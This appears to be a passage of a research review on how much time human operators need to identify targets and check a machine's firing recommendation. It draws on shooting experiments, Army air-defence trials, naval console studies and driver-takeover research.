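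A person confirming the recommendations of a machine that is right 95% of the time faces the same odds. A more accurate machine makes fewer wrong recommendations, but its operator may be less likely to stop any given wrong one.

People still make these errors when given somewhat longer. In *Examining cognition in action*, Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues (2025) had US soldiers do a drill with replica rifles and life-size projected images, each visible for one second. Twenty-five images showed someone pointing a weapon and five showed someone unarmed. Soldiers fired on 29% of the unarmed people at one base and 22% at another. Both rates are lower than that of Head and colleagues' rested infantrymen, but the images and weapons also differed, so the extra 0.4 seconds may not be the reason.

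People also leave time unused. In *Temporal complexity measure of reaction time series*, Mahmoodi, Kerick and colleagues (2023) analysed a virtual-reality shooting task in which 90% of the targets were enemies. The experimenters adjusted how long each participant saw the targets. The average was 0.84 seconds in an easier condition and 0.55 in a harder one. Participants fired after an average of 0.53 seconds in the easier condition and 0.44 in the harder, so they used less than a third of the extra time.

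### Matching faces in 2 to 10 seconds

Shooting experiments provide little evidence about windows of several seconds. Fysh and Bindemann (2017) tested that range in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, using a task modelled on passport control. Students saw a student ID photo next to a recent portrait and decided whether both showed the same person. About one pair in 13 was a mismatch. This task is closer than the shooting experiments to verifying a machine's identification, since the person compares two pieces of evidence and the answer is nearly always yes.

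In the first experiment, 80 students judged blocks of pairs, with an average of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds allowed per pair. An on-screen gauge showed whether they were keeping up, and they could spend longer on a hard pair if they made up the time later. Their d′ was lower at 4 and 2 seconds than at 10. At 2 seconds they caught 58% of the mismatches. In the second experiment, 60 other students had between 2 and 8 seconds per pair, and they caught 54% of the mismatches at both 4 and 2 seconds. They also leaned towards answering "match" when they had 4 seconds or less.

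Fysh and Bindemann suggest 4 seconds as a possible cut-off for this task, but the evidence for a sharp cut-off is weak. Errors were only 7 percentage points higher with a 4-second limit than with a 10-second limit in the first experiment, and 5 points higher with 4 seconds than with 6 in the second. d′ was no worse at 2 seconds than at 4. The students also answered well before their limits, taking about 3 seconds when they had 8, so the results for the longer limits mostly reflect about 3 seconds of looking. It is unknown how well they would have done if they had looked for all 8.

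Time spent on the task hurt performance more than the time limits did. Over the five blocks of the first experiment, the share of mismatches that students caught fell from 74% to 53%, whatever order the time limits came in. Their ability to tell matches from mismatches (d′) did not change significantly, but they became more likely to answer "match", so they accepted more genuine pairs and missed more false ones. The cause is unclear. More time for each decision probably wouldn't help. Fysh and Bindemann cite earlier studies in which people got worse even when they worked at their own pace, in one case despite regular rest breaks.

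Extra time seems to help most when people know how to use it. Fysh and Bindemann cite one study in which passport officers took longer than students but were no more accurate, and another in which extra time helped some expert face examiners more than it helped students.

### The threat of being hurt

Students matching faces risk nothing if they are wrong, but a crew under attack may die. Experimenters can't reproduce that danger, so they use electric shocks instead.

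In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues (2019) tested 22 civilians and 54 Dutch police recruits. One of two opponents appeared on a screen and drew either a gun or a phone, and the participant had about half a second to shoot if it was a gun. With one of the opponents, a slow or wrong response could bring a shock. Under this threat, both groups shot armed opponents faster and more reliably. The recruits also shot more unarmed opponents, while the rate at which civilians did so did not change significantly.

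Soldiers with more time to decide reacted less strongly to threat. In a virtual-reality experiment by Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (*Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, 2024), 79 soldiers decided whether approaching figures wore friendly or enemy camouflage. A mistake brought a shock in one session and a harmless vibration in the other. Under the threat of shock, the soldiers fired slightly sooner, when the figures were about 5% farther away, and felt less confident. Their d′, a measure of how well they told enemies from friends, didn't change significantly.

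Unclear evidence had a much larger effect. When the experimenters blended the two camouflage patterns, wrong shots rose from about 12% to between 27% and 29%, with or without the threat.

The soldiers could stop the shocks from getting stronger than they liked, and their anxiety scores stayed in the low range, so this result doesn't show that danger hardly affects soldiers' judgment. Real danger appears to be much worse, at least for marksmanship. Hashemi and colleagues cite reports that police shooting accuracy falls from over 90% in training to 50% under real threat.

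### From the rifle range to the radar console

The part of the speed-accuracy curve that applies best to firing decisions is the shortest response times, at which people do no better than chance. An operator who confirms a shot within 0.3 seconds of first seeing a track can't have used anything on the screen.

The times above the floor carry over poorly to a radar operator's task, because a silhouette or a photograph shows all the evidence at once. A radar operator has to combine symbols, numbers and voices, and some of the evidence doesn't exist yet when the confirmation window opens. If the display updates every four seconds (an illustrative figure), a five-second window includes one or two updates, which may be too few to show that an aircraft is turning away. If a pilot takes ten seconds to answer a radio call, the call adds nothing to d′ until the reply, which may then be enough to decide.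 In such a task d′ would rise in steps, and the call would be useless if the window closed just before the reply.

Participants in the experiments also saw each target for the first time when the clock started, so the results do not cover a crew that has already been following the track and may be close to its maximum accuracy from the start.

The soldiers in Head and colleagues' study also worked at a much faster pace, facing 30 silhouettes in about a minute and a half, while a missile crew may go years without a real launch. Real engagements are too rare to make pressing the button a habit, but drills could make it one if nearly all of them end in a launch. The crew's training records would show whether they do.

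A person's result on one task only weakly predicts their result on another, even when the tasks are similar. Zanesco and colleagues also gave their soldiers a computer test in which they pressed a key for every digit except 3. Soldiers who did better on it shot fewer of the unarmed people in the drill, but the correlation was only 0.18, so the test accounted for about 3% of the differences between soldiers. A navy that chose console operators with such a test would learn very little about how any one of them would perform.

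## How long trained crews take to identify a target and fire

In the 1980s the US Army built a range in the New Mexico desert to measure how long a missile crew takes to find an aircraft in the sky, agree on what it is and get a weapon ready. This task has more steps than most laboratory experiments on fast decisions, in which one person looks at one picture and presses a button.

### A battle at one-fifth scale

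The Army named the range the Realistic Air Defense Engagement System (RADES). In *Feasibility of a Realistic Air Defense Experimentation System*, Frederickson, Dawdy and Carter (1982) had compared several ways of simulating an air attack and chosen outdoor scale models, which looked realistic and could carry the heat and radar sources that the weapons needed to aim at. Scale models also shorten the distances, because a one-fifth-scale helicopter at 600 metres looks as big as a real one at 3 km.

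Johnson, Barber and Lockhart first presented the results of the most detailed RADES trial in 1986, and published them in 1988 in *The Effect of Target Background and Aspect Angle on Performance*. They tested 12 two-person teams from an armoured cavalry regiment. The teams used Stinger, a shoulder-fired, heat-seeking missile. The launcher was a training version with a working seeker, and a computer worked out whether each simulated shot hit.

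In a Stinger team, the chief identifies the aircraft through binoculars and gives the order to fire. Meanwhile the gunner sends an IFF query, keeps the launcher pointed at the aircraft and listens for the tone that means the seeker has locked on to the aircraft's heat. The chiefs in the trial had served for about six years on average, but the gunners for only seven months.

Each team went through 20 engagements. Model jets flew towards the team, while model helicopters rose from behind sand dunes and stayed up for 40 seconds. The models were of American and Soviet aircraft, and they appeared against open sky or desert mountains. The teams had about 30 seconds' warning that something was coming, but didn't know what it was or exactly where it would appear.

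The teams worked under a rule called Weapons Tight, which allows a crew to fire only at an aircraft it has positively identified as hostile. The experimenters set the IFF equipment to return "unknown" every time, so the chief had to identify every aircraft by eye. He only had to say whether it was friendly or hostile, not name the model.

### Helicopters: 17 to 19 seconds from first sight to firing

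The helicopter trials give the cleanest times because the helicopters were close enough to identify and shoot at as soon as they appeared. For hostile helicopters, the averages across the different backgrounds and viewing angles were:

- from the helicopter's appearance to a team member calling out that he had seen it: 5 to 6 seconds
- from that call to the chief's identification: about 7 seconds
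- from the identification to the trigger pull: 5 to 6 seconds
- total: 17 to 19 seconds

The standard deviation of the identification time was 2 to 6 seconds, depending on the conditions, so some teams needed well over 10 seconds for a task that took others 4 or 5.

Johnson and colleagues assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that a hostile helicopter could attack effectively after 20 seconds in view. About three-quarters of the hostile helicopters that appeared alone survived that long, though the teams don't seem to have wasted time. They typically fired a second or two before the 20 seconds were up, but the missile still had to fly 3 km.

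*Short Range Air Defense (SHORAD) Engagement Performance Criteria* (Drewfs and Barber, 1990) pools a larger set of RADES trials from 1985 and 1986 and reports similar times. Up to 57 crews with several kinds of missile identified the helicopter an average of 7 seconds after detecting it, and fired 19 seconds after it came into view. The pooled trials probably include the 12 Stinger teams, so they aren't fully independent confirmation.

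Drewfs and Barber also checked the models against an earlier Army test with full-size Cobra helicopters. In both tests, crews took about 16 seconds to identify a helicopter after first seeing it. This match is only limited support for the models, because the times in the full-size test had a standard deviation of around 12 seconds.

### Jets: waiting for a better look

The teams took longer to identify jets that they spotted from farther away. They spotted jets against the sky at an average distance of 8.1 km and identified them 21.6 seconds later. Against the mountains, they spotted jets at 3.5 km and identified them in 10.7 seconds.

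A jet 8 km away is too small to identify even through binoculars, so the chief had to keep watching until it came closer. On average, he identified jets at 3.4 km against the sky and 2.3 km against mountains. Observers at the range noticed the teams' "intense frustration" as they waited with their binoculars raised.

A crew can therefore take much longer to identify a target than it needs once the evidence is good enough. Most of the 21.6 seconds passed before the chief could see what he was looking for. If a machine had prompted him to confirm a target at 8 km within 10 seconds, the target would still have looked like a dot when the time ran out.

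Spotting the jet early helped a little. When teams fired at a hostile jet, it was still approaching about half the time if they saw it against the sky, compared with a quarter of the time against the mountains. But even against the sky, 83% of the hostile jets came within 1.5 km, close enough to drop their bombs, before a missile hit them.

### Which helicopters the teams shot down

The teams correctly identified 87% of the hostile helicopters that appeared alone, but only 67% of the friendly ones. They shot down a third of the friendly helicopters that appeared against the mountains and 8% of those that appeared against the sky.

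The friendly helicopter was a Cobra, which is narrow and hard to make out from the front. When it faced the teams with mountains behind it, they identified it correctly in only 3 of 12 trials and never identified it in 5 of the other 9. When it appeared side-on against the sky, they identified it correctly every time.

Teams correctly identified a side-on Cobra 7 times out of 12 against the mountains and 12 times out of 12 against the sky. They took 6.4 seconds against the mountains and 5.9 seconds against the sky, so extra time doesn't explain the difference in accuracy, and response times alone wouldn't have revealed it.

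The teams' d′ for single helicopters was also higher against the sky (about 2.8) than against the mountains (about 1.4), counting every shot as a "yes". These figures are rough because each is based on 24 hostile and 24 friendly helicopters. The hostile helicopter was also a larger model than the Cobra, so the teams may have found it easier to recognise just because of its size.

The results for friendly jets are not usable. The teams identified the model F-16 correctly 40% of the time, which was statistically no different from guessing. The researchers blamed the model and replaced it. The low score also makes the teams' 87% score on hostile jets hard to interpret, because a team that answered "hostile" whenever it was unsure would do well on those jets.

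### The seconds between identification and firing

The team spent much of the last 5 to 6 seconds of a helicopter engagement handling the weapon rather than deciding whether to fire. For single hostile helicopters, the seeker locked on about 1.7 seconds after identification, on average, and the gunner fired about 3.3 seconds later. In those final seconds he had to free the seeker to follow the target by itself, tilt the launcher upwards and check that the helicopter was within range.

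The interval between identification and firing is an upper limit on how long the choice to fire took, give or take a fraction of a second. The measured interval is slightly too short because a person typed in the moment of identification after hearing the chief speak, while the trigger pull was recorded automatically. The choice may have taken almost no time, since the teams nearly always fired after identifying a helicopter as hostile. In the single-helicopter trials, they answered "hostile" 53 times and fired 52 times. They identified 11 friendly helicopters as hostile and shot down 10 of them.

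This is expected under Weapons Tight. The rule already determined what to do about a hostile aircraft, so the chief's identification was in effect the decision to fire. But it also means that the seconds after identification gave almost no protection against a mistake, because the gunner was busy with the launcher and the procedure did not require the chief to check again.

Someone other than the gunner could use those seconds to confirm the identification. Simply adding five seconds to the end of the procedure would probably have saved few of the 10 friendly helicopters, unless it let someone see them better.

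### When crews took longer and still got it wrong

In 1989, the Army tested crews with three weapons: Stinger, the vehicle-mounted Chaparral missile and the rapid-firing Vulcan gun. Barber reported that these crews were slower and less accurate than those tested earlier (*Short Range Air Defense (SHORAD) Engagement Performance Criteria Development and Validation*, 1990). In the summer trials, the average time to identify the first or only helicopter was 8.5 seconds for Stinger crews, 10.6 for Chaparral crews and 7.7 for Vulcan crews. They correctly identified 38% to 51% of friendly helicopters and fired at 30% to 39% of them.

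The type of aircraft explains much of this. Vulcan crews recognised the Cobra, which they knew well, as friendly 87% of the time. They recognised the CH-3, a large American transport helicopter, as friendly only 14% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Barber points out that the CH-3 shares features with the Soviet Mi-8, so crews probably saw it well enough but misidentified it. More time to look would not have corrected that, but more training with pictures of the two helicopters might have.

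Barber suggests that crews did worse on friendly aircraft in general because they tended to call an aircraft hostile when in doubt. The 1989 trials also used Weapons Tight, a rule that tells crews to hold fire unless they are sure, but the rule no longer restrains a crew that resolves its doubt this way.

Distance made crews slower and less accurate. In the autumn trials, Stinger teams took 9.4 seconds to identify a Soviet Mi-24 helicopter at 3 km and were right every time. At 5 km they took 14.8 seconds and were right half the time. The samples were only nine and ten teams, but the result fits the speed-accuracy curve. A long decision time can therefore indicate poor evidence.

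When several aircraft appeared, crews were under time pressure and identified the later ones faster. Chaparral crews in the summer trials took 10.6 seconds to identify the first helicopter, 6.9 for the second and 5.8 for the third, but their score for identifying hostile helicopters fell from 78% to 61% and then to 19%.

Most of the decline in accuracy seems to come from helicopters that the crews didn't get to, and less of it from quick, wrong answers. The score counts an unidentified helicopter as an error. Chaparral crews faced 36 hostile helicopters as third targets, but there are identification times for only 10 third targets. Barber attributes the decline to hurry, and the crews did answer five seconds sooner.

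Experienced Vulcan crews took 6.0 seconds on average to identify two types of Soviet helicopter, while trainees took 9.3. Among Chaparral crews, who came from the National Guard, higher-ranking soldiers were slower. Barber thinks this may be because they had only recently switched to that weapon, and concludes that recent, intensive practice predicts performance better than years of service.

### The times the Army thought reasonable

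Barber used these results to recommend standards for qualifying crews. The standards are a useful guide to what people who had watched hundreds of engagements thought soldiers could do. For helicopters, the recommended limits were the same for all three weapons.

| Standard for helicopters | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect after it appears | 4 s | 6 s | 10 s |
| Identify after detection | 5 s | 7 s | 9 s |
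| Fire after detection | 9 s | 12 s | 15 s |
| Correct identifications, at least | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Friendly helicopters fired at, at most | 20% | 25% | 30% |

An easy target was a single familiar helicopter, 1 to 3 km away and at least partly side-on. A hard one could be 5 to 7 km away, facing the crew or accompanied by others.

Barber describes the limits as a compromise between what the threat required and what was "humanly achievable". Under them, a crew could qualify while taking 12 seconds from detection to firing and shooting at one friendly helicopter in four. Many crews fell short of these limits. In the summer trials, 47% to 62% of first identifications met the 7-second standard, depending on the weapon.

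In the hardest cases, the target could also disappear before the time allowed by the standard ran out. A helicopter might stay in view for only 10 seconds, and crews were allowed that long just to detect it.

### Picking out a ship in 2, 4 or 6 seconds

The Stinger trials recorded how long crews chose to take. In *Effects of Image Exposure Time and Size on Ship Identification on Television*, Whitehurst and Grossman (1980) instead set a deadline for 12 Navy pilots and bombardier/navigators to study its effect. The Navy was considering an anti-ship missile that would send television pictures back to an operator, who would pick the target while the missile closed in.

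The airmen learned to recognise one ship among 11 scale models. They then watched sets of five ships on a screen, shown one at a time for 2, 4 or 6 seconds each, with two seconds between ships. They could say when they saw the target, which committed them to attacking it, or stay silent if they weren't sure. After each set they also had to pick one of the five, guessing if necessary.

The smallest images, which simulated a ship 26 km away, were seven television lines high. The airmen almost never volunteered an answer for these, however long they had. When forced to choose, they were right about half the time with 2 or 4 seconds and 38% of the time with 6 seconds.

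The two larger image sizes gave them something to work with. Combining the results for both sizes gives:

| Time on screen | Named the right ship | Named a wrong ship | Stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 51% | 8% | 42% |
| 4 s | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| 6 s | 78% | 6% | 16% |

The airmen attacked the wrong ship hardly more often with 2 seconds to respond than with 4, but they failed to respond twice as often. They were instructed not to respond if they felt uncertain, and they seem to have followed that instruction. A short deadline may therefore lead one crew to miss targets and another to fire on friendly forces, depending on what each crew does when unsure.

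Whitehurst and Grossman conclude that 4 seconds is close to the best viewing time under their conditions, since 6 seconds added little. The conditions were favourable, because the airmen worked in a quiet room, looked for a single ship that they had practised on 60 times, and knew that it would appear exactly once in each set. When forced to choose after 2 seconds of viewing, they picked the right ship 85% of the time at the larger sizes, which suggests that they often had a good idea of the answer by then. The extra 2 seconds may mainly have made them confident enough to commit to it.

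The 4 seconds also apply to each ship. Whitehurst and Grossman cite an earlier analysis of a missile approaching five widely separated ships, in which the operator had 3 to 5 seconds to inspect each one. In many cases the operator could identify only two or three of the five before having to choose.

### A console with too many aircraft

At a radar console, most of the delay can come from waiting for an operator's attention. *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment (TEWA)* (Jorgensen and Strub, 1979) describes a 1975 test of the Missile Minder, a van from which a crew directed several anti-aircraft missile batteries. Three officers and six enlisted men worked in teams over six nights against computer-simulated raids of different sizes.

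In each crew, two operators sat side by side. The first watched for a change in a track's symbol, selected the track with a cursor and pressed switches to find out whether it was friendly or hostile. The second chose a battery to attack each hostile track. The crews took 208 seconds on average to identify a hostile aircraft and assign a battery to it, and 57 seconds to identify a friendly one.

The operators took many times longer than the Stinger teams, although the identification wasn't difficult. They only had to notice the symbol and request the answer from the computer. Identification took about 60 seconds, plus 2 seconds for every aircraft in the raid, which suggests that they spent much of the time waiting and doing routine switch work.

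The second operator was already overloaded when eight aircraft attacked together. With 16, assigning a battery took 176 seconds per aircraft. In larger raids the time dropped to about 100 seconds, but the crews assigned batteries to a smaller share of the aircraft they had identified. That share was about 70% in small and medium raids and 49% in raids of 25 or more. Jorgensen and Strub suspect that the operators had switched to a quicker, cruder way of choosing batteries.

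Assigning a battery also took longer when the officer in charge stood behind the operators and told them what to do (131 seconds) than when he sat at the console and did it himself (92 seconds). A rule requiring a separate person to approve each shot could add a similar delay, depending on how that person receives the information and passes on the answer.

The crews' assignment times also rose over the six nights, by about 20 seconds a night, while identification times fell by 13. Jorgensen and Strub think tiredness may have outweighed practice in assignment, the harder job. They couldn't tell how many friendly aircraft the crews attacked by mistake, because faults in the tapes and stray instructions had made the records unreliable.

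### Comparing the times

The tasks differ too much for an average to be meaningful, so the table gives the typical time and the errors for each. An aircraft counts as misidentified if the crew gave the wrong answer or no answer, except in the pooled trials, which count only wrong answers.

| Task | People | Average time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile helicopter, by eye (Johnson and colleagues) | 12 teams of two | 7 s to identify, 17–19 s from first sight to firing | 13–15% misidentified |
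| Friendly helicopter, by eye (Johnson and colleagues) | same teams | 9 s to identify | 33% misidentified, 21% shot down |
| Hostile jet, by eye (Johnson and colleagues) | same teams | 10 s to identify against mountains, 21 s against sky | 13% misidentified |
| Helicopters, pooled trials (Drewfs and Barber) | up to 57 crews | 7 s to identify, 19 s from first sight to firing | 15% misidentified, 23% of friendly ones fired at |
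| Helicopters, summer 1989 (Barber) | 58 crews | 8–11 s to identify | 30–39% misidentified, 30–39% of friendly ones fired at |
| Known ship on a screen, larger images (Whitehurst and Grossman) | 12 airmen | 4 s allowed | 5% wrong ship, 21% no answer |
| Hostile track at a console (Jorgensen and Strub) | 9 soldiers in teams | 208 s to identify and assign a battery | 30–51% of identified aircraft not assigned |

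A fair central estimate for identifying an aircraft by eye is 7 seconds after detection, when the aircraft is close and the crew is alert. Trained people working at that speed made mistakes in about one case in seven at best, so 7 seconds should not be taken as the time needed for a safe decision. None of the trials made crews wait and look again, so it is unknown how many of the mistakes extra seconds could fix.

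All these trials are also decades old. Cameras and displays have improved since then, and a good zoom lens would have cut much of the Stinger teams' waiting. But targets have also become smaller. The teams identified jets at 2.3 to 3.4 km with binoculars. A drone a tenth as long as a jet looks the same size at a tenth of that distance, 230 to 340 metres. If it flies straight at the crew at 50 metres per second, it covers that distance in 5 to 7 seconds, about as long as the Stinger teams took to fire after identifying a target.

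## How long it takes to understand a situation after an alert

The Stinger teams in New Mexico stood ready with launcher and binoculars and had about 30 seconds' warning before each aircraft appeared. When an alarm calls an operator back from another task, she knows much less. Before she can judge one track, she has to find out what else is on the screen, what has changed since she last looked and what it means. That probably adds several seconds to the roughly 7 seconds the teams took to identify a helicopter.

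### Three levels of situation awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what is present, what it means and what it will do next. The American engineer Mica Endsley set out these three levels in a widely used model in 1995. For an operator on a warship, they might look like this:

- **Perceiving:** she notices a track 30 km away that hasn't answered an IFF query.
- **Understanding:** she realises that the aircraft has left the airline route and turned towards the ship.
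- **Projecting:** she works out that at 250 metres per second it will arrive in two minutes.

Perceiving a track often isn't enough to decide whether to fire. An airliner and an attacker can look the same at any one moment and differ only in where they came from and where they are heading. An operator who has only had time to perceive such a track would probably be poor at telling the two apart (a low d′), even if she saw it clearly.

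Experimenters often measure situation awareness by stopping a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking people what was on them. Critics object that this partly tests memory.

### Losing track while a machine does the work

People who only supervise a machine tend to lose situation awareness. Lecture slides from NASA call the problem "out of the loop unfamiliarity" and divide it into failing to notice that something is wrong and failing to understand what it is. People often overlook changes on a display, and they stop checking a machine that nearly always works. One example in the slides is a China Airlines jet whose crew failed to monitor engine thrust. In 1985 one of its engines lost power and the autopilot compensated. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 9 km before the crew regained control.

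Being passive before an alert can also slow understanding. In an experiment on an automated navigation task, people had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide after the software failed. The experimenters thought this was mainly because people had been receiving answers instead of working on the problem. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. An operator who only confirms a machine's recommendations keeps very little control, so she may need more time after an alarm than one who has been identifying tracks herself.

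### Rebuilding a traffic scene after 1 to 20 seconds

A driver is in a similar position when an automated car hands back control. Researchers have studied this handover in far more detail than its military equivalent, and the case for a five-second minimum for weapons draws on one of their experiments.

For *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested 34 licensed drivers aged 20 to 31. Each watched 24 animated clips of driving on a three-lane motorway, lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. The clips showed the view from the driver's seat, including the mirrors, with four or six other cars nearby. After each clip, participants placed the other cars where they had been at the end of it on a top-down view of the road, and marked each as slower than their own car, equally fast or faster. They had no time limit for this.

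| What participants had to report | Viewing time after which they stopped clearly improving |
|---|---|
| Sideways position (lane) of the cars | 3 s |
| Number of cars | 7 s |
| Overall positions of the cars | 12 s |
| Relative speeds of the cars | still improving at 20 s |

The 7-second figure is the least certain. Participants counted the cars somewhat better after 20 seconds than after 7, and the difference just missed the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. The result for speeds is firmer. Lu and colleagues made pairs of clips that ended at the same moment but differed in length, and in 23 of 24 pairs participants judged speeds better after the longer clip.

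Speeds take longer to judge because a viewer has to find a car first and then watch how it moves. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Participants at first divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors, and later looked around less often.

The speed differences in the clips were also small, at most 2.5 metres per second. The fastest car had moved only 7.5 metres relative to the participant's car after 3 seconds, and 50 metres after 20 seconds. Participants would presumably have noticed larger differences sooner, so 20 seconds is not a general figure for how long people need to judge speed.

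Participants who said they had had enough time did not score significantly better on any measure than those who said they had not. If the same is true of weapon operators, asking them whether a confirmation window feels long enough would not show whether it is.

Lu and colleagues think their times may be too short for real driving because the traffic was simple, engineering students have better spatial skills than most people, and nobody was drowsy or busy with something else. But participants also had to report every car, including ones behind them that a driver could often ignore. Lu and colleagues conclude that the time needed depends so much on the traffic that they can't recommend a general figure.

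### Taking the wheel in under three seconds

Drivers take over from automated driving much faster than they come to understand the road. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from the alert, or from the event itself, to the driver's first action, such as braking or steering. It averaged 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds.

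Much of this range reflects how quickly drivers thought they had to act. The average was 2.3 seconds in highly urgent situations and 4.0 seconds in those with little urgency. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took about 1.3 seconds longer, and drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were about a second faster. The average leaves out drivers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because drivers pressed for time may brake or swerve too hard.

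In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers looked up about 0.5 seconds after the alert, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked the mirrors after about 3, as Lu and colleagues report. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that the drivers started to steer or brake after an average of 2.1 seconds when they had 5 seconds before a collision, and 2.9 seconds when they had 7. Many of them must therefore have acted before they knew what was behind them.

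*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) used a measure closer to understanding. Drivers in a simulator worked on another task for more than a minute without looking at the road, then took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a place where a hazard might be hidden. An eye tracker recorded whether they looked for the hazard. Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had 4 seconds. Drivers taking over needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as those in control throughout.

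In another simulator experiment, people played a game on a tablet until the car alerted them to take over driving. They looked at 29% of the hidden hazards when they had 4 seconds of warning and 47% when they had 6.

Researchers have tried to turn such results into recommendations for car makers. Liang and colleagues list studies that recommend alerting the driver between 5 and 15 seconds before the automation reaches its limit. They calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average margin of 6 more seconds, so most of the recommended time comes after the driver has started to act. Drivers may need even longer, because six of the nine studies that compared several warning times recommended the longest one tested.

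Liang and colleagues also think that an alert can come too early, because drivers may take it for a false alarm. A console that raises an alarm before its operator can see anything worth checking could have a similar problem.

### Right decisions from an incomplete picture

People can, to some extent, choose correctly without fully understanding a situation, which makes these times matter less. In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) repeated the clip experiment with 32 students and added a decision task. Some clips ended with a stationary car straight ahead. After each clip, participants had up to 5 seconds to choose between swerving left, swerving right, only braking and doing nothing, and then rebuilt the scene as before.

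Participants decided poorly after 1-second clips. After clips of 3 to 9 seconds, they were right about 95% of the time when there was no hazard and 75% to 80% of the time when there was one. Longer clips did little to improve decisions about the hazards, presumably because it only became clear near the end which lanes the other cars were blocking. Similarly, extra time did little to help the Stinger teams with distant jets until the evidence improved.

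Many participants chose correctly without being able to report the reason. When a car blocked the left lane and the correct choice was to swerve right, 31% of those who did so failed to place a car beside them on the left when they rebuilt the scene. They may have seen the car and forgotten it, or just been lucky. An operator who can't describe the whole radar picture may still have made a judgment about one track.

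The cars' relative speeds took longest to judge, and participants who judged them better also tended to make better decisions (a correlation of 0.43). Accuracy about the number and positions of the cars was almost unrelated to the quality of their decisions. The link with relative speed is tentative, because the study had only 32 participants and the correlation missed the researchers' strict significance threshold.

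In the shortest clips, hazards drew participants' attention away from everything else. At the end of the 1-second clips, 48% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror if the road ahead was clear, compared with 10% if a stationary car blocked it. The researchers compare this to the way witnesses to a crime stare at the weapon. Similarly, a radar operator looking at a flashing symbol might overlook the friendly aircraft next to it. With clips of 3 seconds or more, hazards did not significantly worsen participants' awareness of the other cars.

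### Returning to a military display

Interruptions cause similar problems at military consoles. An operator who turns away to answer a colleague can miss an aircraft changing course, and an ordinary display doesn't show that the course has changed when she looks back. Searching for minor changes can also delay her in finding the important one.

Researchers built a simulated air-defence display for naval operators and compared two ways of catching up on what they had missed: a fast replay, and a table that listed the changes and highlighted the aircraft concerned when the operator selected an entry. The table worked much better. A replay takes time to watch, and the operator still has to spot the change herself.

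*Effects of a Warning on Interruption Recovery in Dynamic Settings* reports that, in a simulation of naval surface and air warfare, operators made better decisions after an interruption if they were warned of it 8 seconds ahead. The 8 seconds is the length of the warning, not the time they took to recover.

Interruptions can do harm even when little has changed on the screen. In *The Chronic Detrimental Impact of Interruptions* (2015), Loft, Sadler and colleagues studied people tracking ships and other contacts in a submarine simulation. The display looked essentially the same before and after each interruption, but the harm was lasting, as the title indicates. So some of the lost time seems to come from picking up an unfinished train of thought, which a list of what had changed would not restore.

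### From the road to the radar console

A radar operator should take longer to understand a situation than a motorist, who sees real cars and has years of practice at predicting what they will do. The operator sees symbols and numbers and may never have encountered a hostile aircraft. The difference should be especially large when the operator has to remember which airline routes cross the area or what a radio call meant.

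However, perceiving can be faster there, because the computer displays a track's speed, height and heading as numbers. An operator needn't watch a symbol for 20 seconds to learn how fast it is moving, so the slow improvement in the motorway clips is a poor guide to how long she needs to read a speed. It is more relevant to trends that the display doesn't show, and to working out why an aircraft is behaving as it is, which takes longer.

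Drivers who are unsure can also brake, which is fairly safe. Many participants in the 2020 experiment braked when swerving would have been better. A missile crew has no equivalent, since people can die whether it fires or not.

Participants in the clip experiments, like those in the shooting experiments, began with no knowledge of the situation. Their times are therefore a better guide for an operator called in by the alarm than for one who was already watching. But even an operator on duty may not be aware of everything. In an air traffic control experiment that Lu and colleagues cite, people knew more about the aircraft they had looked at more often, so an operator can know one track well and the next hardly at all. A whole crew can also lose awareness of the situation, as happened aboard the American cruiser USS Gettysburg before it shot down a friendly jet in 2024.

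A reasonable working estimate is that an operator who knows nothing about the situation needs 8 to 12 seconds to take in a simple scene, though this is based on data from motorists and students. In the example of a missile flying at 600 metres per second, the person had 12 seconds in total. An operator already following the track could use that time for verification, but one just arriving at the console would need most or all of it to find out what she was looking at.

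## How long it takes to check a machine's recommendation

An operator who arrives at a console knowing nothing about the situation may need 8 to 12 seconds to understand a simple scene. She can read a machine's recommendation, such as "hostile, recommend firing", in a second or two and accept it with one press, but she may save that time by not checking whether the recommendation is right.

### Why approving is faster than deciding

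Without a machine, a crew has to search the screen for suspicious tracks, collect evidence about each one, weigh it and choose, all of which an operator skips by simply approving a recommendation.

Some of the saving is harmless. If a computer picks one track out of 40, the operator has only that one to study. At 5 seconds a track, she saves 195 seconds of searching and can still identify the remaining track herself. (She won't find out whether the computer overlooked a threat among the other 39.)

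The saving is more worrying when she spends less time identifying the track. Suppose she needs 10 seconds to identify the chosen track from the evidence, and 2 seconds to read a recommendation and press a button. If she approves after 2 seconds, she saves 8 seconds that she would have spent looking at the evidence. If she reads the recommendation and then identifies the track anyway, she takes 12 seconds, which is longer than if the computer had only pointed out the track.

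Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) similarly argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that checking an AI's warning of a nuclear attack could take as much time as the AI saves, or more. A nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and supporters of AI hope that faster detection would give leaders more of that time to decide. Leaders would still have to check an alarm, because good test results don't show whether it is one of the rare false ones. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, and their workings are often opaque, so finding out why an alarm sounded takes time.

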